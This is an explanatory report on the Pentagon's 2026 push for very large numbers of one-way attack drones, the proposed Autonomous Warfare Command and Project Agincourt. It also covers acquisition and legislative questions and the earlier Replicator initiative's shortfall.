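# The Pentagon's plan for millions of one-way attack drones and the Autonomous Warfare Command

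## What was announced in October 2026, and the terms needed to understand it

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself by flying into its target. Russia and Ukraine use these drones in very large numbers. The United States, which for decades bought fairly small quantities of very capable and very expensive weapons, now wants to use such drones in very large numbers too. On October 14, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military would be "dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and that the number would go "into the millions" in the years after.

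Hegseth spoke on a panel in Washington at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, which brings soldiers and arms makers together. The panel was about Project Agincourt, the interim effort to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command would be a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots, which the Pentagon wants to establish by October 1, 2027, if Congress passes the necessary legislation. Hegseth had announced both the project and the command two weeks earlier (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The civilian heads of the armed services joined him (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The discussion lasted about an hour, and six protesters interrupted the early part, shouting about the US war with Iran, among other things (Sampson, 2026, *‘You’re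 a coward’*).

The stated aim was to add cheap weapons to a force built around costly ones. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that Hegseth argued new companies should find it easier to compete in a market that established contractors and their expensive platforms have long dominated, but said the traditional firms remain important. Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, agreed on the panel that the Army has to make room for newcomers and keep working with its existing suppliers.

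Reuters's report on the September 30 speech, published by The Express Tribune as *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), went further, describing a push to shift from costly conventional platforms to cheaper, AI-driven systems. In the speech, Hegseth credited cheap computing, AI (his word was "superintelligence") and commercial manufacturing with the spread of low-cost precision strike. The October 14 remarks fit a policy of adding drones to the existing force better than one of shifting money away from it.

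### What the sentence leaves open

"This year" could mean calendar 2026, which had eleven weeks left when Hegseth spoke, or fiscal 2027, which had begun on October 1 and runs to September 30, 2027. The services plan and pay for their purchases by fiscal year.

Hegseth seems much more likely to have meant fiscal 2027 than calendar 2026, though his sentence allows either reading. In December 2025, Oliverio writes, the Army announced that a $1 billion initiative would fund about 340,000 small drones for combat units over two years. It expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. If Hegseth meant calendar 2026, he was promising roughly ten times what that schedule allowed, with most of the year already gone, whereas a promise for fiscal 2027 would more or less restate the schedule.

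"Dealing with" is looser still. A drone goes through several stages before a soldier can use it:

- The Pentagon announces that it wants to buy the drone.
- Congress provides the money.
- A Pentagon office places an order with a manufacturer.
- The manufacturer builds the drones and delivers them.
- A unit fields them, which also takes batteries, warheads, control stations and people who know how to fly them.

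Months can pass between stages, and a programme can stall at any of them. An official could therefore truthfully give several very different numbers for the same purchase on the same day.

Journalists interpreted Hegseth's statement differently. Oliverio took him to be describing a stockpile that would grow from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions, which implies drones that the military has received and stored. The Indian news agency IANS, in *US plans millions of drones for future wars* (2026), wrote that the United States plans to "deploy" hundreds of thousands this year. That is a much bigger claim, because it means troops would have the drones. Hegseth used neither "stockpile" nor "deploy" in the sentence that both reports quote.

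The stockpile reading is also a little hard to reconcile with what Hegseth said at Quantico, the Marine Corps base where he announced the command. Vincent quotes his view that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone wins wars. Small drones become outdated quickly because their radios have to be changed once the enemy learns to jam their frequencies. Artillery shells are still useful after ten years in a warehouse, but small drones probably would not be. A large total could therefore describe a reserve that is becoming outdated or a high rate of production, and the rate is probably the more useful number for a military that wants to adapt.

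The public figure for the plan's starting point is in the thousands. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news item based on a release from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), repeats the department's statement that its Drone Dominance effort had delivered thousands of "robotic systems" to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. That category is wider than one-way attack drones, so the number of attack drones could be well below the total.

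The last loose phrase, "one-way attack systems", covers both small drones that cost a few thousand dollars and long-range ones that cost tens of thousands. If "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000, the total would be $1 billion at $5,000 each, or $7 billion at $35,000 each, which is roughly the price of the LUCAS, a long-range American drone modelled on an Iranian one. Two million of the larger kind would cost $70 billion, more than the entire $53.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for drones, defences against drones and related work in fiscal 2027. The December 2025 plan works out at a little under $3,000 per drone, which is too little for long-range weapons. Whatever mix Hegseth had in mind, hundreds of thousands of drones within a year only makes sense if the great majority are small.

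The Pentagon has split the two kinds of drone between different organisations. In a March 3 hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator explains that the Drone Dominance efforts focus on small drones that a pilot steers by video, while the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) leads on larger one-way attack drones. A single total for "one-way attack systems" combines the output of both.

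The Pentagon uses the name "Drone Dominance" for two different things, so a claim about what it will pay for may be true of only one of them. The first is the Drone Dominance Program, which has roughly $1.1 billion to buy small attack drones. The second is the whole $53.6 billion request for fiscal 2027, which is about fifty times as much money and a large part of which would not buy attack drones.

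The Department of War issued an official transcript of the panel the same day, which Targeted News Service distributed. Given the December plan, Hegseth's figure for "this year" most plausibly means that the Pentagon expects to order or receive several hundred thousand drones, most of them small, during fiscal 2027. There is no comparable plan for the "millions." Hegseth gave no date for them, and IANS notes that the roughly $50 billion in extra funding he requested on the panel has been neither approved nor spent. Cancian (2026) reviews Hegseth's recent initiatives in *Reshaping Defense*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and expects all of them, including drone buying, to face a long process.

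### One-way drones, reusable drones and cruise missiles

Most of the armed drones the United States flew in Iraq and Afghanistan were reusable. An MQ-9 Reaper takes off from a runway, fires its missiles and returns. It costs about $30 million, but it can do this for years. Small quadcopters that drop grenades are also reusable, and they cost a tiny fraction as much.

A one-way drone does not return, so it can use its whole battery or fuel tank to reach its target, which extends its range. It is also cheaper to build because it needs no landing gear and its engine only has to run once. Every attack uses up a drone, whether or not it hits anything, so for counting purposes one-way drones are closer to ammunition than to aircraft. A fleet of 300 Reapers would be very large, but an army might use up 300 small attack drones in a day of heavy fighting.

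Cruise missiles are also uncrewed and also fly into their targets, so long-range one-way drones differ from them in degree. The American Tomahawk cruise missile has a jet engine and flies at nearly 900 kilometres an hour. Iran's Shahed-136 drone has a small piston engine with a propeller and flies at about 180. To cover 1,000 kilometres, the missile needs a little more than an hour and the drone more than five. This gives the defender more time to track the drone, warn the target and attack with guns or other cheap weapons that would have little chance against a fast missile. The drone's warhead is also much smaller. It can wreck a radar, a fuel tank or a parked aircraft, but destroying a hardened bunker or a large bridge usually takes a heavier warhead.

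Approximate figures for the weapons that matter most here:

| Weapon | Range | Warhead | Price of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | A few kilometres to about 20 | About 1 to 3 kg | Several hundred dollars to about $5,000 |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | Hundreds of kilometres, up to about 2,000 | About 20 to 50 kg | About $20,000 to $50,000, sometimes more |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | About 1,600 km | About 450 kg | $2 million or more |

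The pilot of an FPV (first-person view) drone watches live video from its camera through goggles or on a screen, and steers by hand until impact. The video and commands travel by radio or through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed. Because a person is watching, the drone can follow a moving truck or fly through an open door. However, every attack needs a trained pilot, and a radio-controlled drone is usually lost if the signal fails too early.

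In its basic form, a long-range drone such as the Shahed-136 works differently. The crew loads the target's coordinates before launch, a small rocket or a catapult gets the drone into the air, and it then follows its route by satellite navigation and onboard sensors, without anyone steering it. Because it flies to a set location and cannot search for an object, it is suited to attacking buildings, fuel depots and airfields, but is a poor weapon against anything that has moved since the crew entered the coordinates. Some newer versions carry cameras and data links that partly overcome this limitation, at extra cost.

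The Pentagon also sorts drones into five groups, mainly by maximum take-off weight but also by altitude and speed. Group 1 is under 20 pounds (9 kilograms) and includes most FPV drones. Group 2 goes up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Group 3 goes up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and includes the LUCAS and the Shahed-136. Groups 4 and 5 contain the big reusable aircraft such as the Reaper. The groups are based only on size and performance, so a count of "Group 1 drones" or "small drones" may include drones that just carry a camera as well as attack drones.

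When officials and companies call these weapons "AI-enabled", they usually mean that software does one or more of four jobs: navigating when satellite signals are jammed, recognising likely targets in the camera picture, keeping the drone on its target during the final approach if the pilot loses the link, and coordinating several drones so that they do not all attack the same thing. A drone that only stays on a target its pilot has picked is very different from one that searches an area and picks its own, though sellers may use the same label for both. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons address how much of the choice of target a person must keep.

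### Two ways of measuring what a cheap drone costs

A drone's price means little unless we also know roughly how often it works. Cost per target destroyed is the price of one weapon divided by the probability that it destroys its target. For example, if a hypothetical drone costs $5,000 and succeeds one time in five, destroying a target takes five drones on average and costs $25,000. If better jamming cuts the success rate to one in twenty, the cost per target rises to $100,000, even though the price of each drone is unchanged.

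This is an average, and a commander who has to stop one particular vehicle will want better odds. With five of these drones, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Getting above 90% takes eleven drones, which cost $55,000. Even that assumes the attempts are independent, which is optimistic, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the second. The calculation also leaves out the pilots, the control equipment and the reconnaissance drone that found the vehicle, which can cost more than the weapon itself when the weapon is cheap.

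The cost-exchange ratio compares what the attacker spends with what the defender spends or loses in the same engagement. If five of the hypothetical drones, worth $25,000 in total, destroy a $1 million vehicle, the ratio is 1 to 40 in the attacker's favour. A defender who fires a $1 million interceptor at a $50,000 long-range drone spends $20 for every $1 the attacker spends, even if the interceptor hits.

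One measure can therefore improve while the other worsens. A drone that the defender shoots down has destroyed nothing, so it raises the attacker's cost per target. But if the defender used an expensive missile, the same failed attack improves the attacker's exchange ratio. Neither measure shows whether the attack was worth making. The $1 million interceptor may have saved a radar worth a hundred times as much, and a rich country can sustain a bad ratio for quite a while, as long as its factories can replace interceptors as fast as it fires them.

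## The Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt

The US Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force recruit and train people and buy their equipment. They supply units to combatant commands, whose commanders run operations and answer to the president through the defense secretary. A combatant commander can give orders to units from different services but generally cannot buy ships or aircraft. A commander who wants a new kind of drone has to ask one of the services for it, and the service may have other priorities.

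Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) to do some of both jobs for drones and robots. That would be unusual, though the United States already has one command that works roughly this way.

### Special Operations Command as the model

The military has eleven combatant commands. Some are geographic. Indo-Pacific Command, for example, covers everything from the waters off California to the western border of India, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog. Others are functional, which means they do one kind of work worldwide. Transportation Command, for instance, moves troops and supplies for all the regional commanders. AutoWarCom would be a functional command and, as Peniston (2026) notes in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, the twelfth overall.

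Hegseth said the Autonomous Warfare Command would have "service-like authorities". The closest existing example is US Special Operations Command (SOCOM). Congress created SOCOM in 1986, six years after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because many members thought the services were neglecting their special forces. The law gave SOCOM's commander a separate budget and the power to develop and buy equipment that only special operations forces need. The services still pay for everything ordinary. For example, the Air Force buys a standard C-130 transport aircraft, and SOCOM pays for the guns and sensors that turn it into a gunship. Because SOCOM has its own acquisition chief and contracting officers, it can sign a contract for this equipment without first getting a service to include it in its budget.

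SOCOM's history also suggests that a command can open well before it has the powers its founders intended. SOCOM opened in April 1987, but the Pentagon gave its commander control of the budget only in 1989, after Congress had passed further legislation. Cyber Command took longer. It began inside another command in 2010, became a full combatant command in 2018 and gained control of most of its budget in fiscal 2024. Hegseth plans to open AutoWarCom within a year of announcing it.

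The comparison with SOCOM is weak on the question of who buys what. SOCOM has about 70,000 people, and the equipment only they need is fairly easy to identify. Hegseth, however, wants small drones in combat units across the whole military. An infantry squad's attack drone could count as an autonomous weapon, which AutoWarCom would buy, or as ordinary infantry equipment, which the Army would buy. That line gets harder to draw as more units use drones, and a lot of money for the services depends on where it is drawn.

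### From a subordinate command to a four-star one

Hegseth first presented a smaller version of the idea in public on April 29, 2026, when he told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, as DefenseScoop reported in *Hegseth: Autonomous warfare sub-unified command coming soon* (2026). A sub-unified command is a permanent organisation inside a combatant command, as US Forces Korea is inside Indo-Pacific Command. It has its own commander and staff but takes its authority from the parent. Inside Government Contracts described SOCOM as the most likely parent for the new command, partly because the DAWG, which grew out of the Biden administration's Replicator drone initiative, was already there.

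There was some confusion about which organisation Hegseth meant. Eight days earlier, US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, had announced a "SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command" that would use drones and other autonomous systems there (SOUTHCOM, 2026). When DefenseScoop asked whether Hegseth meant this body, a Pentagon official referred the reporter back to Hegseth's testimony. The names are still easy to confuse, but AutoWarCom is a separate and much larger proposal.

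Two months later, on June 29, Hegseth signed a memo creating a buying office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM UxS). The Pentagon released the memo on July 1. A portfolio manager runs a group of related programmes, and this one reports directly to the deputy defense secretary, Stephen Feinberg, which gives the services less opportunity to block a decision.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* describes the office's broad powers. The office covers drones in Groups 1 to 3, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, the software that coordinates swarms, and defences against drones. Its head decides whether a programme may move from development into production, which a service's own acquisition chief usually decides. The office can also influence budget requests, direct the services' contracting, set common technical standards and stop troops from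 receiving a system that is not ready for production. The directors of the DAWG and the Pentagon's counter-drone task force also work under the office but keep their existing staffs.

Hegseth left several expensive programmes outside the new office. The Navy kept its MQ-25 refuelling drone, its Triton surveillance aircraft and its medium uncrewed ships, and the Air Force kept the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a jet-powered drone that flies alongside fighters. The office has the cheap, numerous drones that Hegseth's totals depend on. As of early August, the Pentagon had not named a portfolio manager to run it.

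On September 30 Hegseth went further than he had in April and announced a full four-star command. He argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as quoted by Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. He promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", according to Weeks (2026) in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. He named the preparatory effort Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in heavy armour. The name compares cheap drones to the longbow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that France went on to win the war.

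Hegseth chose Owen West as the project's chief executive and Max Strasiser as its chief operating officer, and both report directly to him. West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader at Goldman Sachs, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies. He knows the SOCOM arrangement well because he oversaw it as an assistant secretary of defense in Trump's first term. Strasiser is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer, an enlisted rank that makes him an unusual choice for such a post. He led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft at the Naval Special Warfare Development Group, better known as SEAL Team Six. West handles money, strategic risk and scale, and Strasiser handles what the equipment has to do in combat.

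Myers and Tucker report that Hegseth added at the October 14 panel that each service would set up a component command, the part of a service that provides forces to a combatant command. SOCOM has four, and their members wear their own service's uniform and follow its promotion system while working for SOCOM. If AutoWarCom copies that pattern, drone specialists would remain soldiers, sailors, Marines or airmen, and the services would keep considerable influence over who fills these jobs and how many there are.

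West and Strasiser sent the latest schedule to senior Pentagon leaders and combatant commanders on November 30. The one-page memo, which Vincent obtained, contains these dates:

- By December 4, 2026, the project sends guidance to the forces and directs the services to create career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, it consults Congress about the command's buying and service-like powers.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon sends President Trump its choice for the first permanent commander.
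- By October 1, 2027, the command reaches initial operational capability, which means that it can do some of its work but not yet all of it.

According to West and Strasiser, the Pentagon has also approved AutoWarCom's mission. The command will bring the forces and industry together to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, "while winning the cost exchange". This refers to the cost-exchange ratio, so the command is also meant to make the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission also includes delivering "persistent combat power", which leaves it unclear whether AutoWarCom would direct attacks itself or only prepare drones and crews for other commanders.

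### What needs legislation

Creating the command alone probably does not require new legislation, although Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law. Existing federal law lets a president establish combatant commands, as Trump did in December 2018 when he ordered the Pentagon to bring back Space Command. The Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, but it would not need to approve the command itself.

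Giving the command service-like powers is harder. SOCOM's powers to buy equipment and control a budget are set out in their own section of federal law, and AutoWarCom would probably need a similar law to have them permanently. If Congress does not legislate, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could, for example, lend the new commander some of the portfolio manager's decision-making power, but the next secretary could take it back just as easily. Delegation also creates no new budget. The money would stay in accounts that Congress had set up for the services and other offices, and the Pentagon usually needs approval from congressional committees to move large sums between accounts.

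The Senate was working on its own version of the command before Hegseth announced his. Congress's annual National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy and authorises spending, though separate appropriations bills provide the money. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its draft of the act for fiscal 2027, *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Section 917 concerns a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", which a four-star general would lead, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

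Accounts differ on whether the bill would require the Pentagon to establish the command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended that the Senate "mandate" the command. The committee itself uses the word "permitting", and Inside Unmanned Systems also describes the section as optional for the Pentagon. The committee's description of its own bill is better evidence, so Section 917 would allow Hegseth to establish the command but would not require him or a successor to do so.

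The Senate's command would also be weaker than the one Hegseth described at Quantico. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, it would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy commercial drones from online marketplaces faster than normal programmes allow, whereas Hegseth wants powers like those of a service. The Arms Control Association adds that the Senate's command would train forces and write doctrine, and that its forces would operate "through other combatant commands". The mission statement leaves open who would direct the drones in a war, but under the Senate's plan a regional commander would do so after the autonomous command had made them ready.

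The House has its own version of the bill, and the two chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* highlights a House provision that orders an update to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. At the end of November, West and Strasiser were still planning their talks with Congress and preparing for the possibility that no legislation would come. Even if Section 917 survives unchanged, Hegseth would have to ask for more than it offers or accept a command with narrower buying powers.

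### "Warfighting acquisition" and the ordinary route

At Quantico, Hegseth said that Project Agincourt would try out "warfighting acquisition, not just acquisition that happens at the Pentagon". He had already renamed the Defense Acquisition System the "Warfighting Acquisition System" in a November 2025 speech at the National War College about changing how the military sets requirements, buys weapons and tests them. A reporter for Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Hegseth: Pentagon ‘Fundamentally Reshaping’ Weapons Buying Process*, counted more than 25 uses of the word "speed" in the speech. The ordinary acquisition process is therefore changing too, but its basic sequence of requirement, programme and budget is still a useful comparison for Project Agincourt.

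Officials have described the new method only in outline. According to Vincent's report on the September speech, it would link troops with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. West and Strasiser repeated the point in an October open letter, summarised in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They would measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a solution that works in the field and that industry can produce in quantity. On its page *Autonomous Warfare*, the DIU calls itself the "commercial engine" of the effort and says it will run the competitions that select equipment.

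| | Ordinary route | "Warfighting acquisition", as officials describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Who states the need | A service headquarters writes a formal requirement, often for a weapon that will serve for decades | Front-line troops bring a problem they have met in operations |
| Who tests | The contractor and the programme office test first, then a separate organisation checks the weapon before full production | Troops try equipment and report back to the company; the DIU runs competitions |
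| Who holds the money | The service, in a budget line that it began planning about two years before Congress approved it | Units and officials close to them control a larger share |
| How fast a design changes | A major change can need a new requirement, new tests and a place in a later budget | Troops and engineers revise the design in short cycles, though officials have given no target length |

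Suppose a battalion's attack drones keep losing their video link because the enemy has started jamming their frequency. Under the ordinary process, the battalion reports the problem up the chain of command. The programme office may then have to amend the requirement, negotiate with the manufacturer, test the new radio and find the money. If the change is too expensive for the existing budget, planners who start in early 2027 would normally be working on the budget for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. By then the enemy will probably have changed its jammers several times. The new method could take only weeks, because the battalion's technicians and an engineer from the manufacturer would try another radio on a test range and order a few hundred with money controlled by a nearby headquarters.

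Replacing a radio is a favourable example because the part is small and easy to swap. It also requires the drone to have a standard connection that fits another company's radio, and the portfolio manager has the power to set such standards. Without them, ten units that each solve their own jamming problem could end up with ten drones that need different spare parts and cannot share a control station. Giving units more freedom to choose therefore requires a strong central office to set common standards, and Hegseth has not explained how he would divide the work between that office and the new command.

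Giving front-line units money to buy drones is also difficult because a battalion commander cannot legally sign a contract for the government. Only a contracting officer with a written warrant can, and the military has a limited number of them. The Pentagon could send contracting officers to the front, or it could let units order from a catalogue of drones already checked and priced by an office in the United States. The catalogue seems more practical, and the portfolio manager's remit includes such marketplaces. Units could order from it quickly, but they would get new designs only as fast as the central office added them.

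Testing involves a more serious trade-off between speed and safety. Troops are good judges of whether a drone flies well and hits its target, but they are less likely to discover that one warhead in ten thousand goes off during transport, or that the batteries catch fire after six months in a ship's hold. Separate test organisations exist partly to find rare faults, and partly because the company selling a weapon and the unit that wants it both have reasons to be optimistic. A one-in-ten-thousand fault will probably never appear among a few hundred drones, but would appear about a hundred times among a million. A faster process can leave some software and radio problems unresolved, but the case for hurrying safety tests on explosives weakens as the purchase grows.

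Congressional appropriators also want stable procurement plans, which can conflict with rapid change. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee urges the services to resist "dramatically changing their requirements and procurement requests from year to year". It has a good reason, since companies build factories when they can expect steady orders. The committee also warns the Pentagon against using multiyear contracts for programmes whose designs are still immature.

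The two aims may be compatible if Congress commits to a quantity and leaves the design open. For instance, it could fund 100,000 small attack drones a year for five years and let the Pentagon change the radio or replace the supplier whenever troops find something better. Manufacturers would have some assurance that the market will last, although no single company would be sure of keeping the contract. Congress would also be approving weapons before it knew their details, and its committees have tended to resist such open-ended budget lines because they make it harder to tell what the money bought.

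### The dispute over a separate command

The Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) objected to the Senate's proposal on June 30, three months before Hegseth announced AutoWarCom. In its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision*, the AFA told the leaders of the Armed Services Committee that Section 917 would "greatly complicate" the development, purchase and use of uncrewed systems in all the services. The AFA advocates for the Air Force and Space Force and could be expected to defend the Air Force's control of its aircraft, but its concern is reasonable. A naval drone has to survive salt water and land on a moving ship, while an infantry drone has to fit in a backpack, and their users know these needs best. A central buyer might accept a common design that suits nobody very well.

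The Pentagon has long argued about central control, and a congressional staff member told Inside Unmanned Systems that the dispute is over how long it should last. One side would centralise the work while the technology is young and return it to the services once the technology matures, and the other wants a permanent command. Staff members also said that the Senate's idea drew partly on Ukraine, which set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia, which followed in 2025. Both countries were fighting a large war, so their commanders learned daily which drones worked. An American command would have much less of that information in peacetime, though it could collect some from exercises and from operations such as those against Iran.

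If the aim is only to buy drones faster, the June memo weakens the case for a new command, because the portfolio manager can already approve production, steer contracts and set standards across the services. The magazine suggested in August that the office gave the Pentagon a way to decline the Senate's offer, but Hegseth chose to have both the office and a new command. A determined secretary can also buy quickly without a new command. From 2007, Robert Gates used a task force and emergency priority to send thousands of mine-resistant trucks to Iraq, after the ordinary system had moved slowly.

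A command could train drone units and make the services practise together, which the portfolio manager's office cannot do because it has no troops. A four-star commander would also argue for drones, year after year, in meetings where the service chiefs argue for ships and aircraft. Gates's trucks were an urgent answer to roadside bombs in one war, and the effort could end when the need did. Drones, however, will need new tactics and parts for as long as opponents keep adapting. Hegseth seems to have had this in mind at Quantico, where he said that the plan was "no one-off" and promised career paths for specialists. Trained people and lasting support are stronger reasons for the command than faster purchasing.

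The new headquarters will take experienced people from existing offices, at least at first. West, for instance, stepped away from the DIU, which is supposed to run the competitions that AutoWarCom will rely on. A deputy or contracting officer who joins Project Agincourt can no longer work on the programme buying drones now.

Cancian writes that some of Hegseth's initiatives have support from both parties and others face opposition. The command probably has some support, since a Senate committee proposed a similar one first. The 18–9 vote is weak evidence of how much, because it covered the entire defence bill.

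Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch raised a different objection after the April testimony. She told Wilkins (2026), in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, that focusing only on "maximum lethality" is incompatible with protecting civilians. She wants safeguards that would apply no matter which organisation controlled the weapons. But a command that judges itself by speed would have a particular incentive to treat such safeguards as delays.

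The schedule also limits what AutoWarCom can contribute to Hegseth's first target. The command is due to open on October 1, 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028. If "this year" meant fiscal 2027, the hundreds of thousands of drones he spoke of would be needed before then. The portfolio manager, the services and the existing Drone Dominance Program would have to order and receive them, with Project Agincourt helping where it can. AutoWarCom could matter a great deal for the later "millions".

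## Replicator: the earlier attempt to field drones in large numbers

On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator Initiative. She wanted to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025 at the latest. The military seems to have received only hundreds by then.

Hicks asked for "attritable" systems, meaning ones cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. These included reconnaissance drones, boats and underwater vehicles as well as one-way attack drones.

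Hicks's main concern was China. She said Replicator would help overcome the Chinese military's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces", according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Many cheap systems would be harder to destroy than a few expensive ones, and China could end up spending more to shoot them down than the United States spent to build them. General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, told an August 2025 panel that he had concluded several years earlier that China could out-produce the United States and that the American lead in technology was shrinking. He saw uncrewed systems as a way for a smaller force to be in more places, according to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *Replicator and Beyond* (2025).

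But the United States was badly placed to compete on drone numbers. The Chinese company DJI controlled about 90% of the consumer market, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. American companies made advanced drones in small quantities, largely because the Pentagon was a picky customer. Hicks's second goal was therefore to find a faster buying process that the Pentagon could repeat with other weapons, which is partly where the name Replicator comes from.

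### Speeding up programmes that already existed

Hicks later put the cost at about $1 billion over two years, split roughly in half. She had little freedom in how to raise it. A month before the launch, Senate appropriators had warned the Pentagon against starting new programmes outside the yearly budget. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, their history of the initiative, explain that her team therefore planned to use money the services already had for suitable drones and to ask Congress for permission to move other funds. (Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter.)

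This probably shaped what Replicator could buy. The quickest options were drones that a service had already developed and budgeted for, and most of those were not designed to be as cheap as the drones used in Ukraine.

Hicks saved time mainly by running approvals in parallel. Normally a regional command states a need, the Joint Staff checks it, and a service confirms that a particular system meets it, with a memo passing from one office to the next. Stating the needs and choosing the systems can take one to two years. Hicks's team put the officials on one secure call instead. The DIU coordinated the work, the services ran most of the purchases, and Hicks met every quarter with senior leaders to remove obstacles. She approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the launch, and the first deliveries came in the late spring of 2024.

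The best-known choice was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target. The Pentagon also selected Anduril's Altius-600, which the Marine Corps bought as an attack drone, and two reconnaissance drones, Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100. Anduril's Dive-LD underwater vehicle was reportedly on the list too, along with uncrewed boats. In the summer of 2024, Hicks approved a second group that put more emphasis on software, and seven companies received work on it.

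The Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems in all, more than half of them Switchblade 600s, according to Air Force Times. Dividing the $1 billion by that total gives roughly $330,000 to $400,000 per system. The money also paid for boats, underwater vehicles and software, so this figure overstates the price of a typical drone. Still, it is more than a hundred times the average in the Army's December 2025 plan for small drones.

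### How many arrived

The best public evidence comes from T.S. Allen, who ran this part of Replicator at the DIU until June 2025. At the Brookings panel that August, he said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left, with "thousands more on contract" and still coming off the assembly line. He called the result "sort of mission accomplished", which is fair if the goal was to order thousands of systems, but Hicks had promised to field them.

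Several other publications give the same number but add little independent support. The Congressional Research Service attributes its figure to one former defence official and links to the Brookings event. Responsible Statecraft takes the figure from the Congressional Research Service, and Aviation Today (2025) quotes Allen directly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified but "seems" to be in the hundreds. The exception may be DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025), which refers to several current and former officials but names only Allen for the figure.

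Allen was also describing the situation about two months before the deadline, and more drones arrived after he left. But to reach even 2,000, the lowest number that could count as "multiple thousands", the Pentagon would have needed a sudden jump in production. If the total was already close to 1,000 in June, the first 1,000 would have taken about a year, and the second 1,000 would have had to arrive in under three months. That is possible if a factory had just expanded, but it seems unlikely.

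Officials were more positive. In June 2025 Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards delivering and fielding thousands of systems. A Belfer Center study cites the DIU as reporting that the planned quantity was on track. Neither statement includes a count of deliveries. The Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop one around the deadline, shortly after a DIU official described Replicator at a conference as a "prototype effort". Hicks, who left office in January 2025, and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether the Pentagon met the goal on time, and that it may have done so since.

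Hicks kept most of the systems and budget lines classified because she wanted China to know that the drones were coming without learning which ones. That may have been sensible, but it prevented outsiders from checking the result, and some members of Congress complained that they had too little information to oversee the initiative.

### Why the total fell short

Manufacturing capacity is probably the most important reason. Aditi Kumar, the DIU's former second-in-command, said at Brookings that AeroVironment was still making the Switchblade 600 "in the single digits" when the Pentagon chose it for Replicator. More than half of the planned total depended on increasing that rate. Hicks and Sherman add that high winds and wildfires in southern California shut down some of AeroVironment's production in early 2025. A plan that relied on several similar drones from different factories would have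 been disrupted less.

Late budgets made this worse. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defence budget six months late. It never passed a regular one for fiscal 2025, and instead kept the Pentagon on a stopgap that largely froze spending. Manufacturers are reluctant to expand factories for orders that may not come. A $500 million item that seems to match Replicator's second year became law only in July 2025, less than two months before the deadline, which was too late to produce many drones in time.

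Price also limited how many drones the Pentagon could buy. Kumar said that American drones comparable to the Shahed still cost around $150,000 to $200,000 each, when the aim should be $10,000 to $50,000. At a quarter of the price, the same budget would have bought about four times as many. High prices explain why Hicks promised thousands of drones rather than tens of thousands, though not why drones already on order were late.

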